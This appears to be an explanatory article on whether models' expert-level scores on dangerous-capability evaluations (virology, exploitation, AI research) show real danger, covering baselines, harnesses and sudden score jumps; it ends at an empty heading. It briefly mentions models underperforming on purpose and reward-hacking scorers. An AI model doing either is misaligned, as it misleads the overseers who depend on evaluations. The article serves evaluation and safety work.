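# Whether expert-level performance on hard AI evaluations is evidence of dangerous capability

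## The inference from a high score to a dangerous capability

AI developers test new models for abilities that could help someone cause a catastrophe. The tests focus on hacking, on biology and chemistry that could be used to make weapons, and on AI research, where a capable model could help build even more capable ones faster. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests before they release a model, and use the results to decide who gets access to it and with what protections. Government institutes and independent groups also run their own tests.

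For some years models did badly on most hard AI evaluations. They now match or beat human experts on many, including the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a perfect score for the company's Astra model on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Such a score measures performance on a test, and inferring a dangerous capability from it takes an argument with several parts, each of which can fail separately.

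### Terms and threshold levels

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that would let a model, or a person using it, cause severe harm that would otherwise be much harder to cause. An ability to do damage that anyone can already do with a search engine does not count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

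A harmless example makes the other terms easier to introduce. Suppose a town wants to stop untrained people from rebuilding bicycles, and needs to know whether a language model would enable them to do it. The town shows the model photographs and descriptions of 100 faulty bicycles and counts how often it names both the fault and the right repair. This is an *evaluation*, a set of tasks that testers give a model under fixed conditions and score to estimate what it can do. Ten professional mechanics then answer the same questions without manuals and average 60 out of 100. This average is the *expert baseline*, the score that qualified humans reached on the same tasks under stated conditions. With manuals, the mechanics might have averaged 75.

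A model that scores 15 cannot tell a worn chain from a bent gear hanger, so it probably could not talk a beginner through a rebuild. The town therefore has a *rule-out test*, which means that failing it is good evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but passing it leaves the question open. If the model scores 80, nobody yet knows whether a beginner with the wrong spanner could act on its advice. The town might also decide in advance that once a model can get a beginner through a full rebuild, its maker must restrict access. That would be a *capability threshold*, a level of ability, named in a developer's safety policy, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards. The town would define this threshold by what happens in the workshop, without reference to a test score.

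Real thresholds have the same form. *CB Threat Models* summarises Anthropic's CB-1 threshold as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and then deploy, known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and, since a May 2026 revision, applies to a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the weapons' development, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. OpenAI uses two levels across all its fields. High covers abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical covers those that open a qualitatively new route. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

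These definitions may change, because OpenAI is rewriting its framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company was still assigning the Critical level in November 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### Why developers began with tests that models failed

The early tests served mainly to support claims that models were safe. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explained in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that companies implicitly relied on low scores, since a model that does badly on a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon. This was a sensible way to start because automated questions run quickly, whereas studies with human participants take far longer and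 need experts. It also meant that nobody had to work out how much knowledge of biology an attacker needs, as long as the models plainly fell short of it.

Expert performance then became a convenient cutoff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, calls human expert capability a "natural threshold for ruling out risk" in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. If a novice with a model performs well below experts on a key technical task, the developer can take this as evidence that the obstacle remains. The Forum states that this use of experts assumes people with well below expert ability would not pose an unacceptable risk.

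A rule-out test checks for something that the dangerous work requires. If nobody can guide a rebuild without recognising a worn chain, a model that cannot recognise one cannot guide a rebuild. A model that passes may still be unable to guide one, because the rebuild requires much else. Similarly, if a blood test almost never misses a disease, doctors have good reason to send home people who test negative, but a positive result alone is a poor basis for treatment.

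Developers have built this asymmetry into their procedures. In the sequence that the Frontier Model Forum describes, a developer first compares the new model with an older one that it has already judged safe. If the new model is clearly weaker, the developer can stop there. Otherwise, the developer looks for "bottlenecks", skills that domain experts believe attackers need and now lack. If the model has every such skill that anyone can identify, the developer may add precautionary safeguards or run a more expensive simulation of the threat, such as a trial in which novices attempt a safe stand-in for the harmful work with and without the model's help. Similarly, if a model stays below pre-set scores on OpenAI's automated tests, the company's safety group may conclude that the model has not reached a threshold and stop. Higher scores call for a judgement on all the available evidence, and sometimes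 for deeper research.

However, failure is weaker evidence than this suggests. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests can show that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. Their reason is that nobody has a principled way to check the quality of *elicitation*, the prompting, tools, time and training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. They cite CyberSecEval 2, a computer security test on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a common class of memory flaws. Researchers on Project Naptime then gave the same model a better *harness*, the software that supplies tools, memory and repeated attempts. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. A model might also underperform on purpose.

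Rule-out tests are still useful despite this objection, but their value depends on how hard the testers try. Barnett and Thiergart accept that when the danger is misuse by people, testers need only find what an attacker could find, not everything the model can do. A model's failure is therefore some evidence that it lacks a dangerous skill if the testers tried at least as hard as a likely attacker would, and weaker evidence if they ran the questions once with default settings. Even after thorough testing, a failure is evidence only about the skill tested. Frontier Model Forum points out that a model that fails at devising new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

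AI models are failing fewer hard evaluations. Researchers released LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology skills, in July 2024. By September, Transformer reports, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to confidently rule out one of its thresholds for AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI needed more than three further weeks, and expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, to conclude that Astra had reached that level.

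### The argument in four premises

Someone who infers a dangerous capability from an expert-level score is relying on four premises, whether or not they state them:

1. The comparison with experts is fair.
2. The model produced its answers by the tested skill, and not by recall, narrow training or exploited scoring.
3. The skill extends to the real work that the test stands for.
4. Lack of that skill is what now prevents severe harm.

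Therefore, the model has a dangerous capability.

Suppose the model scores 80 on the bicycle test and the mechanics score 60. The comparison is unfair if the model could search the internet while the mechanics worked from memory, or if the mechanics specialised in racing bicycles and half the photographs showed cargo bikes. Time limits and pay also matter, since people who earn nothing for a right answer may not try very hard. The model is just as good at the task whatever the baseline, but a biased baseline makes the claim "above expert level" unreliable, and much of the alarm comes from that claim.

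Premise 2, that the model used the tested skill, can be false even when the comparison is fair. The photographs may come from a repair forum that was in the model's training data, answers included (*contamination*). The developer may have trained the model heavily on pictures of bicycles, which raises the score without improving related abilities (*specialised fine-tuning*). Or the scoring program may accept any answer that lists every possible fault, and the model may have learned to write such lists (*reward hacking*). After Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built a new test from 20 severe flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than the company's previous model, so recall of old cases does not explain the whole improvement.

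Premise 3 concerns the real work, and naming a fault from a photograph is also a different activity from repairing it. Researchers use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a model answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly, one can expect a similar rate on further questions from the same set, but real attacks do not come from that set. A test may overstate a model's ability because its problems are tidy and have known answers, or understate it because the rules exclude an approach that would work outside the test.

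Even if all of this holds and the model can talk beginners through repairs, it may make no difference in the town, because beginners already have repair videos but lack a workshop. Premise 4 is about what prevents harm today. OpenAI's policy includes a version of it. The company tracks a capability only if the harmful outcome is "net new", meaning that the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of about 2021. For biological weapons, the obstacle may be access to restricted materials and specialised facilities, which better advice does not provide.

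Good test design can do much to establish whether the comparison was fair and the skill genuine, but very little to establish whether premise 4 is true, because that premise concerns attackers, their supplies and the tools they already have. A developer could therefore run a flawless evaluation and still not know whether its model is dangerous.

Modest doubts about each premise also add up. Someone who is 80% confident in premise 1, and 80% confident in each later premise given the ones before it, should be only about 41% confident that all four hold (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). That figure is not the probability that the model is dangerous, since the model could be dangerous in a way the test didn't measure.

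### Skill without danger, and danger without expertise

A model's lead over human experts measures danger only where a lack of expertise is what stops attackers. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is harmless, and doubling its margin over the world champion would not change that, because stronger chess play doesn't help anyone cause a catastrophe. The comparison is fair, since the program and the grandmasters play with the same board, rules and clock. There is also little doubt about the skill, because the program wins from positions that no one has played before, and a checkmate leaves little room for exploiting the scoring. The program would be harmless even if its skill carried over to every chess game anyone will ever play.

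An assistant that is mediocre at breaking into computer networks could still break into more of them than a skilled human, because it works all night and costs almost nothing. If a skilled human intruder gets into one target in five and can attempt ten a month, he breaks into two networks a month. An assistant that gets into one in a hundred but can attempt 100,000 a month would break into a thousand. It would still look far below expert level on a test of skill, so anyone using the expert baseline as a cut-off would pass it as safe.

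These numbers are invented, but Barnett and Thiergart raise the same concern, warning that systems below human level could enable unprecedented attacks through automation. OpenAI defines its High level for computer intrusion partly by whether a model removes the bottlenecks that now limit the volume of attacks. Its High level for AI research likewise describes the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, though no single assistant of that kind would outclass the company's best people.

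Being able to make many attempts with little effort helps most when failures have few consequences and one success in a hundred is worth having, as in network intrusion. Making a pathogen is closer to the opposite case, because it takes a long chain of steps that all have to go right. With ten steps and a 70% chance of success at each, the whole chain succeeds about 3% of the time, unless the person can notice each failure and try again. The assumption that help below expert level is tolerable is therefore more plausible for biological weapons than for network intrusion, and a developer that applies the same expert cut-off to both is probably too relaxed about intrusion.

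A pass on a dangerous-capability test invites two opposite errors. The more comfortable one is to dismiss it as test-taking, on the grounds that exams are not the real world. A developer that used to cite low scores as evidence of safety is in no position to say this. Let D stand for "the model has the dangerous capability". Before anyone knows the result, the probability of D must equal the average of its probabilities after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is:

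P(D) = P(D | pass) × P(pass) + P(D | fail) × P(fail)

If failing an evaluation would have lowered the estimated probability that a model has a dangerous capability, passing it must raise that probability. The increase may be slight, particularly when everyone expected the model to pass.

The other error is to treat every pass as proof of dangerous capability. This ignores premises 3 and 4, and it would mean that the chess program needs the strictest safeguards a company has. A model that saturates a test, scoring too high for the test to show its limits, is not necessarily dangerous, as Transformer observes, but its developer needs another way to show that it is safe. Chan expects the argument for safety to shift from what a model cannot do to whether close supervision would stop it.

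## What counts as expert human level

Whether a model performs above expert level on a test depends on which experts it is compared with and whether they can confer. In the bicycle example, the model scored 80 and the ten mechanics averaged 60. Suppose the best mechanic scored 85 and all ten together scored 95. The model would then beat the average mechanic but lose narrowly to the best one and clearly to the group. Its maker could still truthfully announce that it outperforms professional mechanics, without mentioning the other two comparisons.

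Premise 1 requires a fair comparison, and its fairness therefore depends on which experts the model has to beat. The right choice of experts depends on the threshold. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic training, and on a virology test relevant to it, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview sets the bar at the average expert's score. That bar is too low for CB-2, which now concerns replacing world-leading specialists. On a test relevant to CB-2, Anthropic compares models with the top quarter of the human participants and with the best of them.

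### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. All had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither the writers nor the reviewers knew who the others were. The organisers then removed every question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

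To set the baseline, SecureBio asked virologists to name their areas of expertise and gave each of them questions chosen to match. This favoured the virologists, because they only had to answer questions about methods they claimed to know. They could also use the internet, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The virologists averaged 22.1%.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, which people usually compare with the experts' 22.1%. However, o3 answered the whole test, while each expert answered only a part matched to their expertise. SecureBio also made a fairer comparison, scoring o3 against each expert on that expert's own questions, and o3 still beat 94% of the experts.

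Later models have scored higher.

| Who answered | Score | Score after Anthropic changed its test software | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, on matched questions | 22.1% | | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | | Anthropic |
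| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 58% | Anthropic |

Small differences between models in this table mean little. When Anthropic updated its software to support newer models' settings for thinking and effort, Mythos 5 went from three points behind Opus 5 to four points ahead, though neither model had changed. The gap to the experts is more than 30 points, far too large for a shift of this size to explain.

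The way scores are reported can also distort comparisons between models and experts. Anthropic tested several versions of Mythos Preview, including one without its safety training, and reported the highest score on each automated test because it wanted to estimate the most the model could do. The experts' figure is an average, so the comparison can favor the model. Refusals can have the opposite effect. On two related biology tests, SecureBio found that Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did very well on those they answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers would understate what such a model knows, but leaving them out would judge it only on the questions it answered, which may not be typical of the rest.

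A developer can learn very little from even a fair comparison with experts if the standard is too low. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. By 2026, models had been meeting that standard for about two years, so nearly everyone would have predicted that a developer's new model would pass.

### Why the experts averaged only 22.1%

An average score of 22.1% seems surprisingly low for experts answering questions in their own fields. It could mean that the test is very hard, that virologists specialise more narrowly than the question sets were designed for, or that the baseline is weak. Only a weak baseline would count against premise 1.

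To make the test hard, SecureBio removed questions that a web search could answer and kept problems on which virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance. The official answer to each question is a consensus among a few virologists, so a score partly measures agreement with those virologists. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying this consensus, and that leading models were surprisingly good at it. The consensus may sometimes be wrong, and then a correct answer is marked as incorrect. SecureBio saw a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the official answers.

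Narrow specialisation probably explains part of the low average too. The 68 authors each contributed about seven questions, drawn from problems they had encountered. A virologist can be good at a method without having encountered the particular failure a colleague wrote about. SecureBio's author recalls that during a PhD the normal response to a failed experiment was to ask several colleagues, each with years of practice in a specific technique. If that is how virologists solve such problems, they will score low on a test that makes each of them work alone.

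Experts might do much better if they could confer. If each of five virologists had a 22% chance of knowing an answer, independently of the others, at least one of them would know it about 71% of the time (1 − 0.78⁵ ≈ 0.71). That figure is optimistic for a team, because questions that one expert can't answer tend to be hard for others too, and the group would still have to recognise which member was right. Even so, a model scoring 57% could be far above the individual expert and no better than five experts conferring.

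SecureBio could check whether its expert baseline was too low by paying experts for each correct answer and giving them more time. A sharp rise in scores would mean that it was. It could also look for faults in the answer key by showing it to experts and asking whether they agreed with it. Finally, it could test for narrow specialisation by restricting each person to problems with techniques they use every week.

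Better conditions would probably raise the experts' 22.1% average somewhat. But it would have to rise to about 2.6 times that level to match Mythos Preview, and the experts already had internet access and questions matched to their expertise. The claim that leading models beat a typical virologist working alone on these questions would therefore probably still hold with a better baseline. Showing that they beat virology laboratories would require a different experiment.

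### The sequence-design task

Dyno Therapeutics, which uses AI to engineer gene therapies, provides a different kind of baseline. Since 2018 it has given one task to 57 people from what Anthropic describes as the leading edge of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. Each participant receives a small set of RNA sequences, which are chains built from four chemical letters, and an experimental measurement for each sequence. Participants learn almost nothing about where the sequences came from or what they do. They have to work out how the letters affect the measurement, predict the measurements for a second set of sequences, and design new sequences that would score as high as possible. The data are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

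Dyno grades the two parts separately. The prediction score is a Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of the sequences with the true one. It equals 1 if the rankings agree exactly and is close to 0 if they are unrelated. The design score is the true value of the best sequence the participant proposed.

Dyno told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on the task. Anthropic gave each model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor, standard scientific software and up to one million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It ran each model eight times and set two thresholds in advance. A model passes the lower threshold if its mean score beats the 75th percentile of the human participants, and the higher one if its mean beats the best participant's score.

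This is a much closer match than most comparisons offer, but it isn't exact. The models' two-hour limit covers only their use of tools, whereas the humans' two to three hours also had to cover reading, thinking and typing. Some participants took the test years ago and probably had worse software than the models. The participants did have good reason to try, though. Anthropic's card refers to them at one point as "candidates", which suggests that Dyno used the task in hiring.

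Mythos Preview cleared the lower bar on both parts but not the higher bar on either. It beat the 90th percentile on prediction. Up to 14 of the 57 participants may have designed better sequences than the model's average run, and five or six may have predicted better. Anthropic's description of the model in its card as the first to "nearly match leading experts" fits these results better than its claim elsewhere in the card that the model can match the top performers in the US labour market.

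Later models have come closer to the best human results. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 again beat the 75th percentile on design and the 90th on prediction, and that one of its eight runs produced a better design than any human participant. It reports that Mythos 5.1 had a similar average on prediction and that one run beat the best human. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed in September, describes only modest differences from Mythos 5.1 on the chemical and biological tests overall.

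A model can score above the best human in a single run by luck. If a model were exactly as good as the participants, so that its eight scores and their 57 came from the same distribution, it would have the best of the 65 results about 12% of the time (8/65). Each new model also gets two chances, one on prediction and one on design. The mean scores are better evidence that these models are strong, because luck in one run affects them much less.

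The best human score also tends to be higher when more people take the test. On average, the best of ten people is at about the 91st percentile of the population they come from, and the best of 57 is at about the 98th. A developer that wanted to claim its model had beaten the best human could make this much easier by testing fewer people.

Anthropic also ran a version of the task in which each model received eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and was allowed 24 hours of tool use. Mythos 5 improved on most measures and Mythos 5.1 on all of them. Anthropic notes that these results are not comparable with the human baseline, because no participant saw earlier attempts. They may still matter more than a fair comparison with people for estimating danger, which depends on what a model can achieve under generous conditions, since someone misusing a model would not stop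 after two hours or throw away the previous day's work.

### Averages, best attempts and human hours

A model's mean score estimates what a user gets from one ordinary attempt, while its best score estimates what a user could get from many attempts if they can tell which one succeeded. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries (1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83). Someone attacking a computer can often see at once whether an attempt worked, so the best score is a reasonable guide to the threat. Someone designing a biological sequence has to make it and measure it to find out whether it works, so the mean is the better guide when that person has no laboratory.

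Repeated attempts don't always help. BioMysteryBench is an Anthropic test of 99 questions about real biological datasets, such as which organ a tissue sample came from. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* reports that Mythos Preview tried each question five times. On questions that at least one human expert had solved, it usually got all five attempts right or all five wrong, so more tries would add little. On questions no expert had solved, when it succeeded, it typically did so in one or two of the five attempts.

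Some tests express human level as hours of work instead of a human score. A "40-hour equivalent" bar is the score the testers believe a skilled person would reach after 40 hours of work. One of Anthropic's AI research tasks is to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic counts a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to one hour of human work, 200-fold as eight hours and 300-fold as 40 hours. Mythos Preview's best result was a 399-fold speed-up.

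Converting this result into 53 hours of work would be a mistake, because scores on Anthropic's scale are far from proportional to time and the scale has no bar above 40 hours. The eight-hour bar is a 200-fold gain, and the 40-hour bar is only 300-fold. The result also doesn't measure performance on other jobs that take a person a week. Even which bars a model clears can depend on the test conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard harness, just under the eight-hour bar, and 427-fold with an experimental one, well above the 40-hour bar.

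The number of hours an expert would need may be a guess. When outside testers gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, it rediscovered four of the five key insights, and the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. No engineer had attempted the full problem, so the testers extrapolated from people who had worked on a simplified version.

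### Comparisons with panels and teams

BioMysteryBench also shows how using a panel of experts can make a baseline misleading. Up to five experts tried each question, and Anthropic called a question "human-solvable" if at least one of them got it right. Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on these 76 questions, which Anthropic regards as matching human experts. But the panel as a whole scored 100% on them by definition. If only one expert in five had solved each question, the average individual would have scored 20%. The model's score could therefore be far above the average expert's even though it is below the panel's.

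The 23 questions that no expert solved have the opposite problem. The panel scored zero on them, again by construction, so any correct answer from the model looks superhuman. Mythos Preview answered about 30% correctly, but a sixth expert no better than the first five might also have solved a few. To claim that the model can do what humans can't, Anthropic would have to show that new experts also fail these questions.

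Anthropic has also compared teams that all had a model's help. In an exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models to plan how to protect a crop against an engineered disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists, two of them world-leading, and the other three were general microbiologists. After 16 hours, independent graders rated two of the three generalist teams above all three specialist teams. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage in knowledge.

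This is weak evidence because there were so few teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the generalists would occur one time in five. The result is more surprising if one expected the specialists to win easily. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, although the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists.

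Neither exercise included a team without a model, so neither measured how much the model contributed. The graders of the first exercise gave their expert opinion that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested that estimate.

### What a fair comparison must report

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a published standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developers should state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the model's test, and justify summarising the human results by anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model. A developer with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as the scores of earlier models.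 *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with the standard and found that developers' practice differed noticeably from it.

The cases above suggest that developers should report the spread of human scores as well as the average, since a reader who knows only that virologists averaged 22.1% can't tell whether the best of them scored 30% or 70%. Developers should also state how many attempts the people and the model each had, and whether the model's score is a mean, a best run or the best of several versions. People and models should answer the same questions, or developers should publish a separate comparison on the questions both answered. Developers should also report pay and other incentives, and how the testers counted refusals.

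Anthropic's account of the Dyno task meets most of these requirements, although it omits the hardware and software the human participants used. It is detailed enough to replace "expert level" with a comparison readers can check. On prediction, Mythos Preview's average over eight runs, each with two hours of tool use, beat about 51 of 57 specialists, who had up to three hours, but did not beat the best of them.

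## How to read a jump from below the experts to above them

Suppose the model that scored 15 on the bicycle test has a successor that scores 80 a few months later. The mechanics averaged 60, so the maker's models have gone from well below the professionals to well above them in a single release. A drastic change inside the model could explain the jump, but there are two more ordinary explanations. The model may have improved at its usual pace on a test where scores rise quickly. Or the town may have tested the two models differently, for example by letting only the newer one enlarge the photographs.

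A jump can therefore come from the model, the scoring scale or the way of testing, and often from more than one of these. If the model improved unusually fast, forecasts based on earlier models are out of date. If the scale produced the jump, the forecasts may have been right, and earlier progress didn't show up in the scores people were watching. If the testing changed, older models may be more capable than anyone thought. They would also be more capable than anyone thought if they had underperformed on purpose.

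### Why steady progress can look sudden

Exam designers often use a formula from item response theory, a statistical theory of testing, to relate a person's ability to the chance of a right answer. It works for models too:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here p is the probability that the model gets a question right, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the steepness, or how sharply p rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, p is 50%.

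With a = 1, a model must gain 2.77 in θ to go from 20% to 80%. It starts 1.39 below the difficulty, since ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39, and must finish 1.39 above it. In a hypothetical series of seven models, each is 1.39 higher in θ than the one before.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | −4.16 | −2.77 | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
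| Expected score | 1.5% | 6% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98.5% |

Progress is perfectly steady, but the score barely moves at first, climbs 30 points in each of two releases, and then barely moves again. If experts average 60%, the developer's models go from far below them to far above them within those two releases. A short test exaggerates the jump. On a 50-question test, model 1 would get every question wrong nearly half the time, and its developer might think it had no ability.

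Whether real progress is fast enough to do this depends on how steep the test is. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, treating each test as one question. They fixed the steepness of one test, WinoGrande, at 1 and estimated that the best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year. At that pace, a gain of 2.77 takes about five years, but a test five times as steep needs a gain of only 0.55, which takes one year. Tests are steep when their questions are all about equally hard, because a model that can answer one can soon answer the rest. Ho and colleagues observe that most recent tests saturate within one or two years.

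### Tasks made of many steps

Scores can rise even more sharply on long tasks. Suppose a task has 32 steps, the model must get every one right, and its success at each step is independent of the others. At 90% per step, it completes the task 3% of the time (0.9³² ≈ 0.03). At 98% per step, that rises to 52% (0.98³² ≈ 0.52). In the item-response formula with a = 1, this per-step improvement requires an ability gain of only 1.69. A tester who counted correct steps would see the average rise from 28.8 to 31.4 and probably wouldn't call that a jump.

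Some tests are this long. One of the network-attack simulations in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a report by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps.

The steps of a real task are rarely independent, however. If a model that can do one step can nearly always do the others, 90% success per step could mean close to 90% completion. The true completion rate will usually lie between 3% and 90%, and the rise will be less abrupt than in the simple calculation.

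A harness that allows retries could also raise the score without any change in the model. If the model notices each failure and gets one more equally good try, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99%, and its chance of completing the chain rises from about 3% to about 72%.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that large language models had "emergent" abilities that smaller ones lacked. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of how they were scored. They applied the arithmetic of the 32 steps to text. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and only a perfect answer of L tokens counts, the model scores about p to the power L. As p rises, this score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

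"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from the scoring rule, using GPT-3 models of different sizes doing arithmetic. When only an exact answer counted, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. When the same answers were scored by how many corrections each one needed, they improved smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

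Other researchers then found jumps that remained when the scoring changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two large multiple-choice exams. Performance rose sharply only after the models' prediction error on their training text had fallen below a certain point. This held for both accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task, the runs fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, which smooth improvement alone would not produce. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the choice of measure explains some, but not all, reported jumps.

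These experiments mostly concern larger models or longer training, not successive commercial releases, so they cannot show what caused any particular jump in 2026. They do show that both explanations are possible, so nobody should assume either one.

Even when the scale explains a jump, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that people usually care about whether a model completes a task, and that researchers may identify the smooth measure only after the jump has surprised them. Showing that progress was smooth makes the next jump easier to predict, but this jump still matters to an attacker who needs all 32 steps. That attacker gets little from a model that completes the chain 3% of the time and a great deal from one that completes it 52% of the time.

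### Why the human line has no special place on the scale

An expert baseline is a score like any other, and the item-response formula converts it to a level of ability. On the bicycle test, with a = 1, the average mechanic's score of 60% corresponds to an ability 0.41 above the test's difficulty. The formula has no term for human performance, so a model passes this level in the same way as it passes any other.

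The ten mechanics working together scored 95%, which puts the line for them 2.94 above the difficulty. A model at 80% still needs to gain 1.56 to match them, which is more than half of the gain from 20% to 80%.

Test design helps to explain why models often seem to leap just as they reach human level. A test on which experts scored 2% or 98% would be little use for comparing them with anything, so designers aim for a score in between. Scores also rise fastest in that middle range, so models tend to pass the expert baseline while their scores are climbing quickly, even if their ability is growing steadily.

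Passing the expert level can still matter in practice, because it may change what people do. Someone who can hire a mechanic has little reason to ask the model until it is better, cheaper or more discreet. It can also matter under safety policies, because a threshold such as CB-2 is defined by comparison with people, and developers have used expert scores as a cutoff for ruling out danger.

### When the testing changes instead

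ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest example of a jump caused by how a model is tested, although it doesn't test for anything dangerous. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the test's maker, ARC Prize, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

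The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same minimal interface and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. With this harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

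Many people then compared the wrong numbers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread, which TNW had also printed, was Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. On the same harness, then, the rise was still 55 points, and the other 37 points came from the change of harness.

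According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the tools its developer made for it. The Standard harness is better for judging whether a new model is a break from earlier ones. The higher score is usually more relevant for estimating danger, and here the higher-scoring harness also cost less, at about $19,000 for the run against $26,000.

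Changing the harness can affect a score more than changing the model. On Anthropic's code-speeding task, the experimental harness more than doubled Opus 4.6's speed-up, from 190-fold to 427-fold. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold with the standard harness, about twice Opus 4.6's speed-up with the same harness but slightly below its experimental result. Results also vary within one harness. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, reached 252-fold with the standard harness, well above Opus 4.6's 190-fold.

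Testers sometimes change the conditions by accident. Anthropic discovered that its software had been limiting models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time even when they could handle a million, so it reran Opus 4.6 with the limit corrected. If it had corrected the limit only for the new model, some of the apparent progress could have come from the software fix.

A jump from a better harness is still a cause for concern. It means the model already had the ability and earlier tests missed it. The same harness can also improve models that people already use, so the danger can increase without a new release.

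### How Anthropic measured Mythos Preview

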